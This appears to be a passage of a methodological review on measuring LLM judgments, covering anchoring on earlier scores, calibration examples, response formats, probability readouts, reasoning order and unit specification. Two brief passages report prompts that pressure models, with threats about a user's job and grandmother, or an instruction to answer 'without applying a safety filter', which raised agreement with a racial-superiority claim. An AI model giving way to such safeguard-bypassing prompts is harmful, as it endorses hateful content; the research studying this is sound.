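The table compares the earlier-score condition with the no-history condition. Cohen's $d$ is the difference in mean scores divided by their typical spread, so a small shift can produce a large $d$ if a model's scores vary little.

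| Model | Shift in score (95% interval) | Cohen's $d$ | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 (−1.14 to −0.25) | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 (−0.46 to −0.36) | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 (−0.33 to −0.22) | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 (−0.30 to −0.21) | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 (−0.32 to −0.15) | −0.51 | −8.9 |
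| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.00) | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 (−0.05 to −0.00) | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 (−0.05 to +0.04) | −0.02 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw an earlier low score, though the shift was tiny for two of them. The increases in pass rate for the two larger Llama models could be due to chance.

The number alone may not have caused these shifts. The earlier-score condition also gave the attempt number, and a judge may infer that a text on its fourth attempt has already failed three times, especially as every earlier score was below the pass mark. The judge could therefore have lowered its rating because the text had failed before, and not because the earlier scores pulled the rating towards them. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that separating these explanations would require a matching prompt with an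 irrelevant number. Using earlier scores above the pass mark would also help, because a pull towards those scores should raise the rating.

Two follow-up tests on GPT-4.1 differed on whether an earlier score in the prompt pulls the new score towards it. On one piece of creative writing, the average score fell from 5.00 with no history to 4.80 when the prompt described the text as a revision, and to 4.36 when it included an earlier score. The drop was about the same whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, although a pull towards it should have been stronger for 1.0. On one summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by about 0.27.

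A warning to disregard the history reduced that 0.27 to almost nothing, but the summary still scored 0.46 points lower than with no history. Without the warning, the gap was 0.43. The warning apparently stopped GPT-4.1 from following the size of the number, but not from marking down a text that had a history. Asking the model to reason step by step widened the gap to 0.63. On a separate task with right answers, classifying messages shown with a wrong earlier label, the same kind of warning did prevent the average loss of accuracy.

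The prompt didn't indicate that the earlier scores were random, so some adjustment by the judges was defensible. But the scores were presented as those of earlier versions, and even a real score for a first draft is weak evidence about the revision. The simplest solution is to leave the earlier score out.

*Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, July 2026) isolated the effect of the number better. Six models looked for grammatical errors in 123 passages from learners' essays. One version of the prompt said that the passage contained exactly two more errors than the annotators had found, and another said exactly two fewer. These two prompts differed only in the number, so a model that followed it completely would report four more errors with the higher number.

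The increase was 3.74 errors for GPT-4o, 3.61 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.54 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.29 for GPT-5.4. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when the prompt gave no number. When told there were six, it listed the same error and five false ones, four of them about spaces before punctuation marks. The increase was only 0.21 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But both Gemini models reported too few errors in every condition, so they may seem resistant to the number in the prompt because they generally list few errors.

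This was a factual task, and Yang points out that the design can't distinguish anchoring from following instructions. The model was told that there were exactly six errors and asked to list them all, so it may have produced six because it took that as an instruction.

Checking ratings against an expected number can be misleading if the prompt states that number. Without a stated number, GPT-5.4 reported 7.3 errors too many on average. Giving the correct number in the prompt reduced the excess to 0.15, but the model's corrections matched the annotators' no better than before (a score of 0.20 in both cases).

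A model's own scores can also act as anchors when it rates several properties in one answer, because the earlier scores are in its context when it writes the later ones. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 rate summaries for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance in one answer. Its scores for coherence and consistency had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.32 for human experts.

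A general impression of each summary could produce the same correlation without one score influencing another. The researchers therefore also varied the position of coherence in the list, this time with GPT-3.5. The rank correlation between GPT-3.5's coherence scores and the experts' was 0.40 when coherence came first and 0.37 when it came last. That small decline suggests some influence from the earlier scores. Using a separate prompt for each property would prevent this.

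### What a scored example can do

Suppose a model is asked to rate how clearly an essay is written, from 0 to 10, and the prompt doesn't say what the scores in between mean. The researcher then adds one or two other essays, with their scores, to the prompt.

| Scored examples in the prompt | Model's rating of the essay |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| A clear essay, scored 8 | 7 |
| A muddled essay, scored 2 | 4 |
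| Both | 5 |

These ratings could all be sensible. The 7 puts the essay a little below the clear example, and the 4 puts it a little above the muddled one. A single example fixes one point on the scale but not the size of a step, so the model has to guess how many points a given difference in clarity is worth. With both examples, it can place the essay between them. If the essay is halfway between the two in clarity and the steps are equal, its score is

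$$2 + 0.5 \times (8-2) = 5$$

But a model that ignored the example essays and only moved its rating toward their scores could give much the same ratings. If it averaged its original rating of 6 with the example's score, it would give 7 after the example scored 8 and 4 after the one scored 2. With both examples, whose scores average 5, it would give 5.5.

The researcher could tell the two apart by attaching the 8 to the muddled essay and showing only that example. A model that uses the example to interpret the scale should rate the target above 8, because the target is clearer than the muddled essay. A model whose rating merely shifts toward the number would still answer 7.

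### Scored examples as calibration

In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (April 2026), Lail and Markham tested whether scored examples make an LLM judge more accurate. GPT-5.4 rated four answers to each of about 1,750 questions from 1 to 10, and a result counted as correct only if the best answer scored higher than the other three. The "high" example was a correct answer to another question in the same category, and the "low" example was an incorrect one. The other versions showed one of each or took the example from a different category.

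| Scored example | Accuracy, one call (%) | Accuracy, average of eight calls (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 81.5 |
| High | 72.4 | 81.0 |
| Low | 73.8 | 81.7 |
| High and low | 72.8 | 81.5 |
| Another category | 72.4 | 81.7 |

The 95% intervals extend about two points in either direction, so only the low example's gain on a single call comes close to being a clear difference. When eight calls were averaged, no kind of example made a clear difference. Lail and Markham suggest that averaging had already removed the noise that an example would otherwise reduce. They don't report the spread of scores for each kind of example, so this explanation is untested.

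The low example also raised the cost of eight calls by about 12%, from 5.0 to 5.6 times the cost of a single call without an example. Showing two examples makes the prompt longer, but the paper gives no separate cost for that version. Adding one sentence about what to look for improved accuracy more and cost less, reaching 83.6% over eight calls at 5.3 times the cost of that single call.

These results are weak evidence on whether examples fix a scale, because the test checked only which of the four answers scored highest. If an example lowered the four scores from 8, 6, 5 and 5 to 6, 4, 3 and 3, accuracy would stay the same. The test would therefore miss any shift, useful or harmful, that affected all four answers equally.

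The way the examples were made also limited what the judge could learn from them. Their scores came from a single rating by GPT-5.4 itself, so they had its usual noise and weren't based on an outside standard. "High" and "low" referred to whether the example answer was correct, so a fluent but wrong answer might still have received a 7. Each question came with a different, randomly chosen example. This isn't a problem when the judge compares four answers to the same question, but if examples do shift scores, ratings of different questions would no longer be comparable.

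No study described here directly shows that a set of scored examples defines a scale for the model, but together the studies suggest that such a set would need at least two items of clearly different quality. A single example doesn't show how much difference in quality one point represents, and it gives the model only one number to drift towards. Two examples scored 7 and 8 would be little better, because a small error in either score would greatly distort the rest of the scale. A third example near the middle would help show whether the points are evenly spaced.

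Example scores should come from people who apply the intended standard, and the prompt should include the same examples for every item. A written description of what each score requires can partly serve the same purpose. To check whether the examples have worked, a researcher would have to measure how far the model's scores are from people's on items that were not among the examples.

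## Forced choices, ratings and free text

Suppose a model that can answer freely writes that assisted dying should be legal only for terminally ill adults, and only if two doctors approve. If it must answer yes or no to "Should assisted dying be legal?", it could say yes because it accepts some cases or no because it rejects most. On a scale from 0 to 10, it might choose 6. All these answers fit the same position, but a researcher who saw only one of them would get a different impression of the model depending on which one it was.

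| Format | Degree | Refusal | Conditions, or arguments for both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice of a side | No | No | No |
| Rating scale | Yes | Only if the scale has an option for it | No |
| Free text | In words | Yes | Yes |

When a model can answer only with a number, a 5 out of 10 may mean indifference, equally strong arguments on both sides, "it depends on the case" or unwillingness to answer.

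The strength of a rating can also change much more than its side. *Navigating the digital spectrum* told Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models to answer the Political Compass Test as centrists. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, this instruction reduced the share of economic propositions on which the most likely answer was "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" from 61% to 21%. The share on which its answer leaned left fell only from 71% to 64%.

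### Forcing a model to choose

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined how much earlier findings depended on forced answers. They found 12 papers that had given language models the Political Compass Test, which offers four answers, none of them neutral. Ten of the 12 used prompts meant to make the model pick exactly one answer.

In January 2024, the researchers gave the test's 62 propositions to ten models, including versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. They first listed the four options without telling the models to pick one. Both GPT-4 versions, one GPT-3.5 version and Zephyr never gave a valid answer. The highest rate of valid answers was 75.8%, from a version of Mistral 7B.

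Only six of 100 sampled invalid answers were outright refusals. Ninety-five included a disclaimer that the model couldn't hold an opinion, but 63 still gave arguments for both sides and 22 gave arguments for one side. Forcing a choice therefore often replaces an answer that had some content, sometimes including a lean that a researcher could have scored.

Röttger and colleagues then added four increasingly forceful instructions. The mildest was "Only answer with the label", and the strongest added that otherwise the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-4 still gave few or no valid answers. The Llama 2 models complied with the plain instructions but stopped when the prompt included bad consequences, while one Mistral version complied every time. These results show that the instruction affects whether a model answers, but not whether a harsher instruction changes which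 side it takes.

In the last experiment, the researchers removed the options and asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B for free text, such as a blog post about the proposition, but still told them to take a clear stance. On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral 7B did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition.

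Röttger and colleagues report that both models gave more right-leaning and more libertarian answers in free text. The economic finding rests on very few cases, since the published percentages are consistent with four of six changes being to the right for GPT-3.5 and seven of ten for Mistral. Every change was from agreement to disagreement, which suggests a simpler explanation. The models may just have become readier to disagree, which would make them look more libertarian wherever agreement counted as authoritarian.

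The order of the options may have contributed. The example prompt lists disagreement first and agreement last, and Rupprecht and colleagues found that models of that period favoured whichever answer came last. Röttger and colleagues didn't vary the order, so the multiple-choice answers may have been too favourable to the propositions. Alternatively, the free-text answers may have been too unfavourable, since a request for an opinion piece may invite criticism.

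Free text didn't remove the effect of wording either. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 propositions across ten versions of the multiple-choice prompt, and on 13 across ten versions of the free-text prompt. Mistral did so on 14 and 10. The researchers recommend testing models in the setting where people will use them and limiting any claim to that setting. Both models are old, and the much newer models in Huang's study made free-text decisions that agreed closely with their ratings, though on a small set of moral dilemmas.

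Instructions that discourage objections can still change newer models' answers. *Navigating the digital spectrum* tested a prompt with the instruction to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When the models wrote an answer before choosing an option, this prompt raised their agreement with a claim of racial superiority by an average of 1.32 steps on the four-point scale, with increases in all 12 combinations of model and reasoning mode. This was the largest effect the researchers highlighted, so it isn't typical of the other propositions.

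### Turning free text into a score

To compare free text with other formats, researchers have to reduce it to a label or a number, usually by having another language model assign each answer to a category. Röttger and colleagues used GPT-4 to label each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. Its labels matched those of human readers for 99 of 100 Mistral texts and all 100 GPT-3.5 texts. The task was fairly easy, because the prompt had asked for a clear stance and 79% of the texts expressed disagreement.

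Even a small error rate matters when the aim is to measure consistency. Suppose a model always takes the same side, and a classifier mislabels each of its texts as the opposite side with probability $e$. If the errors are independent, the share of pairs in which the model seems to change sides is

$$2e(1-e)$$

If a scorer misclassifies 1% of texts, about 2% of pairs will appear to show a reversal even though the answering model never changed its position. With an error rate of 5%, the share is 9.5%. These false reversals are a serious problem when real ones are rare. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that the measured reversal rate for open-weight models depended heavily on which model scored the texts.

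A classifier can also follow its instructions and still lose information if its categories are too broad. Merzlyakova and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B match free-text answers to the options of the original question and label any expression of uncertainty "unknown". "Neither of them", "both of them" and a refusal to discuss the matter could all receive that label. When the researchers read a sample of the answers labelled "unknown", most did express uncertainty, but the classifier had sometimes used the label too readily.

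Another method places the text on a scale by similarity of meaning. The researcher writes a reference statement for each point, such as "I firmly oppose legalising assisted dying" for 1. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then converts the answer and the reference statements into vectors. The cosine similarity between the answer's vector $u$ and a statement's vector $v_k$ is

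$$s_k = \frac{u \cdot v_k}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v_k\rVert}$$

Suppose the similarities to the five statements are 0.60, 0.66, 0.70, 0.78 and 0.66. One simple way to turn them into weights is to subtract the lowest from each and divide the results by their sum. This gives weights of 0, 0.15, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.15, and a score of

$$2(0.15)+3(0.25)+4(0.45)+5(0.15)=3.6$$

*Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) cites a study in which models answered in free text, and an embedding model converted each answer to a rating by comparing it with reference statements. This produced more realistic distributions of ratings than asking models for numbers directly. However, a distribution can be realistic even when individual texts get the wrong scores. "I support legalisation" and "I don't support legalisation" share a topic and most of their words, so an embedding model may place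 them close together. The researcher's choice of reference statements can also affect the score, just as endpoint labels can. Comparing the scores with human ratings of individual texts would show how large these errors are.

### The same items in three formats

Merzlyakova and colleagues put the same items to Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B as multiple-choice questions, as ratings on ten versions of a scale and as open questions. One set consisted of the short stories discussed under midpoints, which come from BBQ, a benchmark for detecting social bias. Half of the stories leave the question open, so the right answer is "unknown". For these stories, the bias score is

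$$s = (1-a)(2q-1)$$

where $a$ is the share of "unknown" answers and $q$ is the share of the remaining answers that follow the gender stereotype. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Model | Bias, choice | Bias, rating | Bias, free text | "Unknown", choice (%) | "Unknown", free text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 16.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 63.5 | 97.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7 | 2.5 | 7.9 | 50.1 | 80.8 |
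| Gemma-3-12B | 10.8 | −0.1 | 9.2 | 79.0 | 66.3 |

Mistral had the highest bias score in multiple choice and the lowest in free text, while Gemma showed the reverse. The ratings are harder to compare with the other two formats because their extremes largely cancelled out.

Solving the formula for $q$ shows that Mistral's score fell in free text because it almost stopped picking either the male or the female person. It picked one in 36.5% of its multiple-choice answers but only 2.5% of its free-text answers. About 72% of the multiple-choice picks followed the stereotype, compared with roughly 78% of the free-text picks. The 78% is based on only about 90 answers, so it doesn't show that free text made the picks more stereotyped. Gemma picked someone more often in free text, but the share of its picks that followed the stereotype fell from about 76% to 64%.

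Whether Mistral became less biased depends on the purpose of the test. The lower score is useful for estimating how often users will read a stereotyped answer, but it is little help in judging which way the model leans when it does give a definite answer.

The detailed results from Merzlyakova and colleagues don't fully support their claim that this change in Mistral was larger than the effect of reordering the options. On items with labels such as "man" and "woman", Mistral's multiple-choice score varied by 23.3 points depending on the order, from 7.4 to 30.7, while its average multiple-choice and free-text scores differed by 16.5 points. Comparing the formats using only one order could therefore have given a very different result.

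For the 158 survey questions about gender, the researchers measured how far the models' answers were from Americans' answers on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1.

| Model | Choice | Rating | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.306 | 0.233 | 0.379 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.317 | 0.171 | 0.373 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.371 | 0.157 | 0.409 |

On opinion questions, Mistral's answers were the closest to people's in multiple choice and the furthest from them in ratings, and Gemma's were the reverse. This reversal may come largely from the averaging and rescaling described earlier, which spread out the rating distributions. Multiple choice and free text were scored the same way, and the ranking hardly changed between them. Gemma was furthest from people in both, and the other two models were close together. The reversal on BBQ is better evidence of a change in behaviour, because multiple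 choice and free text shared a scoring method there too.

### Format and language in Political Compass scores

These three models are small, and all the items were in English. *Navigating the digital spectrum* covers eight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters and 14 languages. In its main experiment, the researchers read the probabilities of the four answers just before the model would choose one, without having it write anything. They varied the language, instructions, answer labels and order of the options.

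Changing the language often moved a model's score by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on axes from −10 to 10. Slovenian and Persian moved the scores about as much as French or German, so the shifts didn't simply depend on how widely a language is used. Models given a libertarian-left persona scored closer to the libertarian-left corner than to the opposite one in every language. The researchers conclude that the models apply much the same political distinctions in each language, and that translation and differences in token probabilities shift the result. They tested language without naming a country, so their data can't show how a model would answer as a Slovenian voter, for example.

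The researchers also had models answer in free text and then choose the option that best matched what they had written. Compared with a direct choice, this moved scores an average of 0.65 points to the left and 0.72 points towards the libertarian end, although the uncertainty intervals included zero. With Qwen's thinking mode on, the shifts were 1.91 and 1.54 points. Only 12 prompts per model matched exactly between the two procedures, so these figures are rough.

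When the text and the final choice were both clear, they agreed in 95.0% of cases. Agreement was only 75.3% for the smallest Gemma model and 88.0% for the next smallest, so scoring errors could make small models look less consistent than they are.

### Reading probabilities or the written answer

When researchers read probabilities instead of text, they usually keep only the valid answers and rescale them to add up to 1:

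$$\tilde p_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_{j \in \text{options}} p_j}$$

Rescaling the probabilities of the valid answers so that they sum to one can force a choice even when the prompt doesn't tell the model to choose. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.02 to "agree", 0.01 to "disagree" and 0.97 to "As", the first word of "As an AI, I don't have opinions". After rescaling, the model appears to favour agreement by two to one, although it would almost certainly have written a disclaimer. Researchers should therefore report the total probability of the valid answers before rescaling.

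The rating a model writes can differ from the one its probabilities imply, even when the valid answers hold nearly all the probability. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) compared the two for ratings of general statements such as "tigers have stripes". The correlation between the written rating and the probability-weighted mean ranged from 0.77 to 0.99. Qwen3-8B wrote its most probable rating for 95–99% of the statements, but OLMo did so for as few as 58% on one question.

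Part of the gap is technical. Suppose a model writes numbers digit by digit and, on a 0–100 scale, gives 80 a probability of 0.3 and 70 and 72 a probability of 0.2 each. The most probable rating is 80, but the most probable first digit is "7", so a model that always picks the most probable token will write 70 or 72. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also cite earlier work finding that the first-token probabilities of instruction-tuned models often don't match their written answers. The statements are also much less disputed than political questions.

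The probabilities a model assigns to each possible score can show a lean that its written score doesn't. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT scored the quality of academic research from 1 to 4 stars and wrote a 3 in two runs of the same query. In the first run, the probabilities were 90% for 3 and 10% for 4, a mean of 3.1. In the second, they were 82% and 18%, a mean of 3.18. Both means lean slightly towards 4, but the probabilities varied between runs of the same prompt.

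Lowering the temperature can turn variation between repeated answers into variation between prompts. When *Navigating the digital spectrum* recalculated its scores at lower temperatures, the answers to each prompt became more definite, but the scores differed more between prompts. The total variation stayed about the same for the larger models. A researcher who used a single prompt at a temperature of zero would miss the variation between prompts.

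Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested 14 recent "decision models", which give a probability for every point on a scale and write no text, so they can't refuse or qualify their answers. The models answered 68 questions from a Lithuanian workplace survey on behalf of 100 real employees, using a short profile of each. Averaged over the employees, the probabilities matched people's answers to each question much better than rounded scores did. Rounding discards minority answers. For example, if a model gives every employee a 40% chance of answering 3 and a 60% chance of answering 4, the rounded results contain only 4s.

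However, the probabilities from all 14 models were worse at predicting each employee's answer than the answer frequencies of other employees. A full distribution can therefore describe a group better than single scores do and still predict individual answers poorly.

### Reasoning before or after the score

A language model generates each token from the tokens before it, so written reasoning can affect a score only if it comes before the score. An explanation written afterwards may simply justify the score. Even when asked for the score first, a model with a thinking mode may reason before it writes anything the user sees.

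Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025), in *Think Again!*, tested what reasoning beforehand does to opinions. Ten models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek 3 and Llama-3.3-70B, answered questions on 20 topics, such as free speech and surrogacy. The five answers to each question ran from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5, and the models could also refuse. They answered directly, after reasoning, or after reviewing their first reasoning and answer. Each model answered every question five times, and its reliability on a question was

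$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{average difference between two runs}}{2}$$

For example, if a model answers "agree" (0.5) in four runs and "disagree" (−0.5) in one, four of the ten pairs of runs differ by 1 and the other six by 0. The average difference is 0.4 and the reliability is 0.8.

Reasoning slightly lowered reliability for nine of the ten models. Average reliability was 0.92 for direct answers, 0.90 after reasoning and 0.88 after self-review, which means that two runs differed by an average of about 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 of a step on the answer scale. Llama-3.2-3B changed the most, from 0.92 to 0.82. These declines fit Wang and colleagues' explanation for their judges, that each run keeps to one line of reasoning.

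Reasoning didn't reliably make the models more neutral either. On a measure of how far answers were from neutral, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.45 to 0.64 and Qwen2.5-72B's from 0.36 to 0.54, while Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 0.79 to 0.69. Kour and colleagues counted refusals as neutral here, so a rise could mean stronger opinions or fewer refusals.

The Qwen 3 results in *Navigating the digital spectrum* seem to show the opposite. With thinking on, the social scores typically varied 56% as much across different prompts as they did with it off, and the economic scores 85% as much. But Kour and colleagues compared single answers to an identical prompt, while the Political Compass scores combine many answers, so opposite changes can cancel out. The thinking and non-thinking modes used different temperatures and other settings, which may explain part of the difference. Thinking also moved the average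 economic score 0.33 points to the left, so the smaller spread wasn't just a more precise measurement of the same position.

### When several ratings are defensible

A model that rates an essay 6 in one run and 7 in the next might mark both scores as reasonable if it could select more than one. In that case, the runs disagree only because the instructions ask for a single number. For such cases, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) distinguishes forced choice, in which a rater selects one option, from collecting a response set, which contains every option the rater considers reasonable.

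Forced choices can hide whether people really disagree, which matters when a researcher uses their ratings to check an LLM judge. Suppose 100 people must say whether a joke is offensive, and 50 answer "yes" and 50 answer "no". All 100 may have found both answers reasonable and picked one arbitrarily, or 50 may have been sure that the joke was offensive and the other 50 sure that it wasn't. A judge that answers "yes" matches half the forced answers in both cases, but everyone would accept its verdict in the first case and half would reject it in the second. Telling the two cases apart requires response sets, in which each person marks every answer they find reasonable.

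Probabilities can't replace response sets, because a model that gives 50% to "yes" and 50% to "no" may consider both answers acceptable, or it may assume that only one is right and be unsure which.

The same method could make tests of form effects more informative. If a model accepts 6 to 8 under one wording and 5 to 7 under another, forced answers of 8 and 5 would exaggerate the change, since the model accepts 6 and 7 both times. Forced answers can also hide a change. A model that accepts 6 to 8 under one wording and 8 to 10 under another could answer 8 both times, even though the range it accepts has moved up by two points.

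Asking for every reasonable rating also changes the form of the question, and a model may list too many. If it lists every score from 0 to 10, its answers will never contradict each other, but they will give no information about the essay. Any report of how much the sets of ratings overlap therefore also needs to give their average size.

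## Stating the dimension and unit of measurement

The question "How harmful is social media to teenagers, from 0 to 10?" leaves open which harm counts, which teenagers are included, what they would otherwise be doing, over what period the harm builds up, and how much harm one point stands for. A model has to interpret each of these to answer, and a change of wording can favour a different interpretation of any of them, as in the invented examples below.

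| Left open | Two possible readings | Wording that favours the second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension | Depression, or contact with dangerous strangers | "How dangerous is social media to teenagers?" |
| Population | The average teenager, or the worst affected | "How harmful can social media be to teenagers?" |
| Comparison | No social media, or other pastimes | "How harmful a pastime is social media for teenagers?" |
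| Period | A year of use, or the whole of adolescence | "How harmful is it for teenagers to grow up with social media?" |
| Value of a point | 10 is the worst social media could do, or the worst anything could do | "…from 0 (harmless) to 10 (catastrophic)?" |

A model's ratings could therefore differ widely even if its estimates of the harm stayed the same. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it estimates that social media causes 4 extra cases of depression a year per 1,000 average teenage users and 20 per 1,000 of the heaviest users. If one point stands for 2 cases, it will rate the harm 2 if it considers average users and 10 if it considers the heaviest. If one point stands for 5 cases, the ratings will be about 1 and 4.

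People also confuse dimensions when a single word covers two. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified processed meat as a Group 1 carcinogen. According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), this caused widespread alarm, largely because the agency didn't make clear that the group describes whether something can cause cancer, not how much it raises the risk. Someone could rate processed meat 10 out of 10 on the first dimension and 1 on the second without contradicting themselves.

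*LLM-as-evaluator in Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2025) sorts the causes of unwanted variation in models' ratings into five groups. The first group includes ambiguity about the property being measured. The paper's guidance on this ambiguity draws on older research into psychological tests and ratings by people.

### The method, step by step

The remedy is to make these choices in the prompt. The steps below apply it to the social media question.

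1. Name one dimension. "Harm to mental health" still covers anxiety, self-harm and much else, so the example uses first diagnoses of depression. Diagnoses are easier to count than depression itself, but their number also depends on how many teenagers see a doctor.
2. Fix the population, comparison and period. The example takes American teenagers aged 13 to 17 and compares three hours of social media a day with none, over 12 months. The comparison must involve the same teenagers. Those who choose to use social media heavily may already differ from those who avoid it, and a comparison of the two groups would mix those differences with the effect of social media.
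3. Choose a unit. Here it is one extra first diagnosis per 1,000 teenagers a year.
4. Define zero and the top of the scale. Zero means that social media makes no difference. The scale also needs negative numbers, because social media might prevent some cases, which a rating from 0 to 10 can't express. A count doesn't need a separate top, but on a shorter scale the top should be a definite amount, such as "20 or more".
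5. If there is no natural unit, describe the levels in between. For the clarity of an essay, 1 might mean that a reader can't find the main claim, 3 that the reader finds it but has to reread some passages, and 5 that the reader can follow every step the first time.
6. Say how to answer when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose a model thinks there is a 70% chance that the true number is 0 and a 30% chance that it is 10. The most likely value is 0, the average is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3, and a cautious answer would be 10. A request for a "best estimate" doesn't say which of these to give.

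The quantity in the example is

$$H = 1000\,(p_1 - p_0)$$

where $p_1$ is a teenager's probability of a first diagnosis during the year with three hours of social media a day, and $p_0$ the probability without it. With invented values of 0.046 and 0.040, $H$ is 6. The same values also mean a 15% increase in risk, so a prompt that asked only "how much higher is the risk?" could lead to an answer of 6 or 15 from the same belief.

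The vague prompt is short:

> How harmful is social media to teenagers? Answer with a number from 0 to 10.

The specified prompt is much longer:

> Consider 1,000 teenagers in the United States, aged 13 to 17, who have never been diagnosed with depression, and two versions of their next 12 months. In version A, each of them spends three hours a day on social media. In version B, they don't use social media at all and spend that time however they like. Everyone else uses social media as usual in both versions. How many more of the 1,000 would be diagnosed with depression in version A than in version B? A negative number means fewer diagnoses in version A. If the evidence is uncertain, give the average of the values you consider possible, weighted by how likely each one is. Then give a range that you think has a 90% chance of containing the true number.

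Suppose the model answers 6, with a range from −4 to 20 (also invented). The researcher can check for contradictions that the vague prompt would have hidden. The answer should be 60 if the prompt asks about 10,000 teenagers, and −6 if it swaps the two versions of the year. But if a rewording moves a rating out of 10 from 6 to 8, the model may just have read the question differently.

Even the long prompt doesn't specify everything, such as whether the teenagers spend their three hours messaging friends or watching videos. Each extra detail also makes the result less general. A researcher can reasonably stop adding details once the remaining interpretations would all lead to much the same answer.

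### Which unit suits which question

| Kind of scale | Example | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural unit | Cases per 1,000 people, dollars, a probability | Outcomes that someone could count or observe | Leaves out whatever the unit doesn't count |
| Standardised unit | Standard deviations on a depression questionnaire | Comparing results from different questionnaires | Hard to picture, and depends on how much people vary |
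| Level descriptions | "The reader has to reread some passages" | Qualities with nothing to count, such as clarity | Fixes the order of the levels, but not equal steps |

The number of cases is a suitable natural unit for health and accidents. Money can be used to compare different kinds of harm, such as medical bills and lost school days, but only after someone has put a price on each. The prompt must also specify whose money to count, because what a family would pay to avoid an illness can differ greatly from what the illness costs the health service.

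Probability suits questions about single events, such as whether a country will ban social media for children by 2030. Asking for a number is safer than asking for a word such as "unlikely". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models rank such words in roughly the same order as people do, but attach higher probabilities to them. Asking for an explanation or using a larger model did not reliably correct this.

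A standardised unit divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation $s$ of the individual scores:

$$d = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{s}$$

The same $d$ can mean very different numbers of additional cases. Suppose social media raises every teenager's score on a depression questionnaire by 0.1 standard deviations, and the scores follow a bell curve. If 8% of teenagers would otherwise score above the threshold for depression, the share rises to about 9.6%, or 16 more per 1,000. If only 2% would otherwise score above it, the rise is about 5 per 1,000. These figures are invented too, but they show why a standardised unit can't replace a count when the question is how many people are harmed.

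Level descriptions seem to work best when they refer to something visible in the text. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges came closest to human raters on visible properties such as verbosity. They did worse where the meaning of a level depended on knowledge outside the text, such as how well learners of English usually write. If a 5 means "excellent for a learner", the prompt should describe what learners' essays are like. The study did not establish whether the gap came from this missing knowledge, shared habits from training, or a tendency to avoid top scores.

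Levels that describe an absence can also lead to judging errors. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) reports a criterion that a response met only if it contained no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response failed because it contained such questions, but then marked the criterion as met. "Answers without asking for more information" would state the same condition positively.

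### Whether a written standard improves ratings

Most of the evidence on this method is indirect, because researchers have tested rubrics far more often than units of measurement. A rubric is a written scoring guide that lists the criteria and usually describes what earns each score.

The closest comparison is in Ranade's MIT thesis of September 2025, *An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for the Assessment of Subjective Qualities*, which studied how people and models judge the formality of texts with and without a reference scale. Both agreed significantly more with labels from people when they had the scale, though the models tended to err on the formal side. This result doesn't show that the scale made a model's ratings more stable when the wording changed. Ranade had also improved the scale over several rounds of testing, so a researcher's first draft might help less.

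Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, presented in June 2026, varied three parts of a prompt for marking university essays:

- Criteria: no rubric, a short summary of the grade boundaries, or the full rubric.
- Calibration: nothing, the usual spread of marks (for example, that about 25% of essays receive a First), or the spread of marks and a warning that models tend to bunch scores near the average.
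- Scoring strategy: give a mark directly, judge three properties first, or choose a grade band and weigh the evidence for and against it.

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 153 psychology essays under all 27 combinations. For each combination, the researchers calculated the root-mean-square error

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-h_i)^2}$$

where $s_i$ is the model's mark for essay $i$, $h_i$ the human mark and $n$ the number of essays. The table shows how much of the variance in the 27 errors each part of the prompt explained, with 95% intervals.

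| Part of the prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Not significant | Not significant | 57% (29–78) |
| Calibration | 24% (3–48) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Scoring strategy | 32% (6–56) | 35% (8–60) | Not significant |

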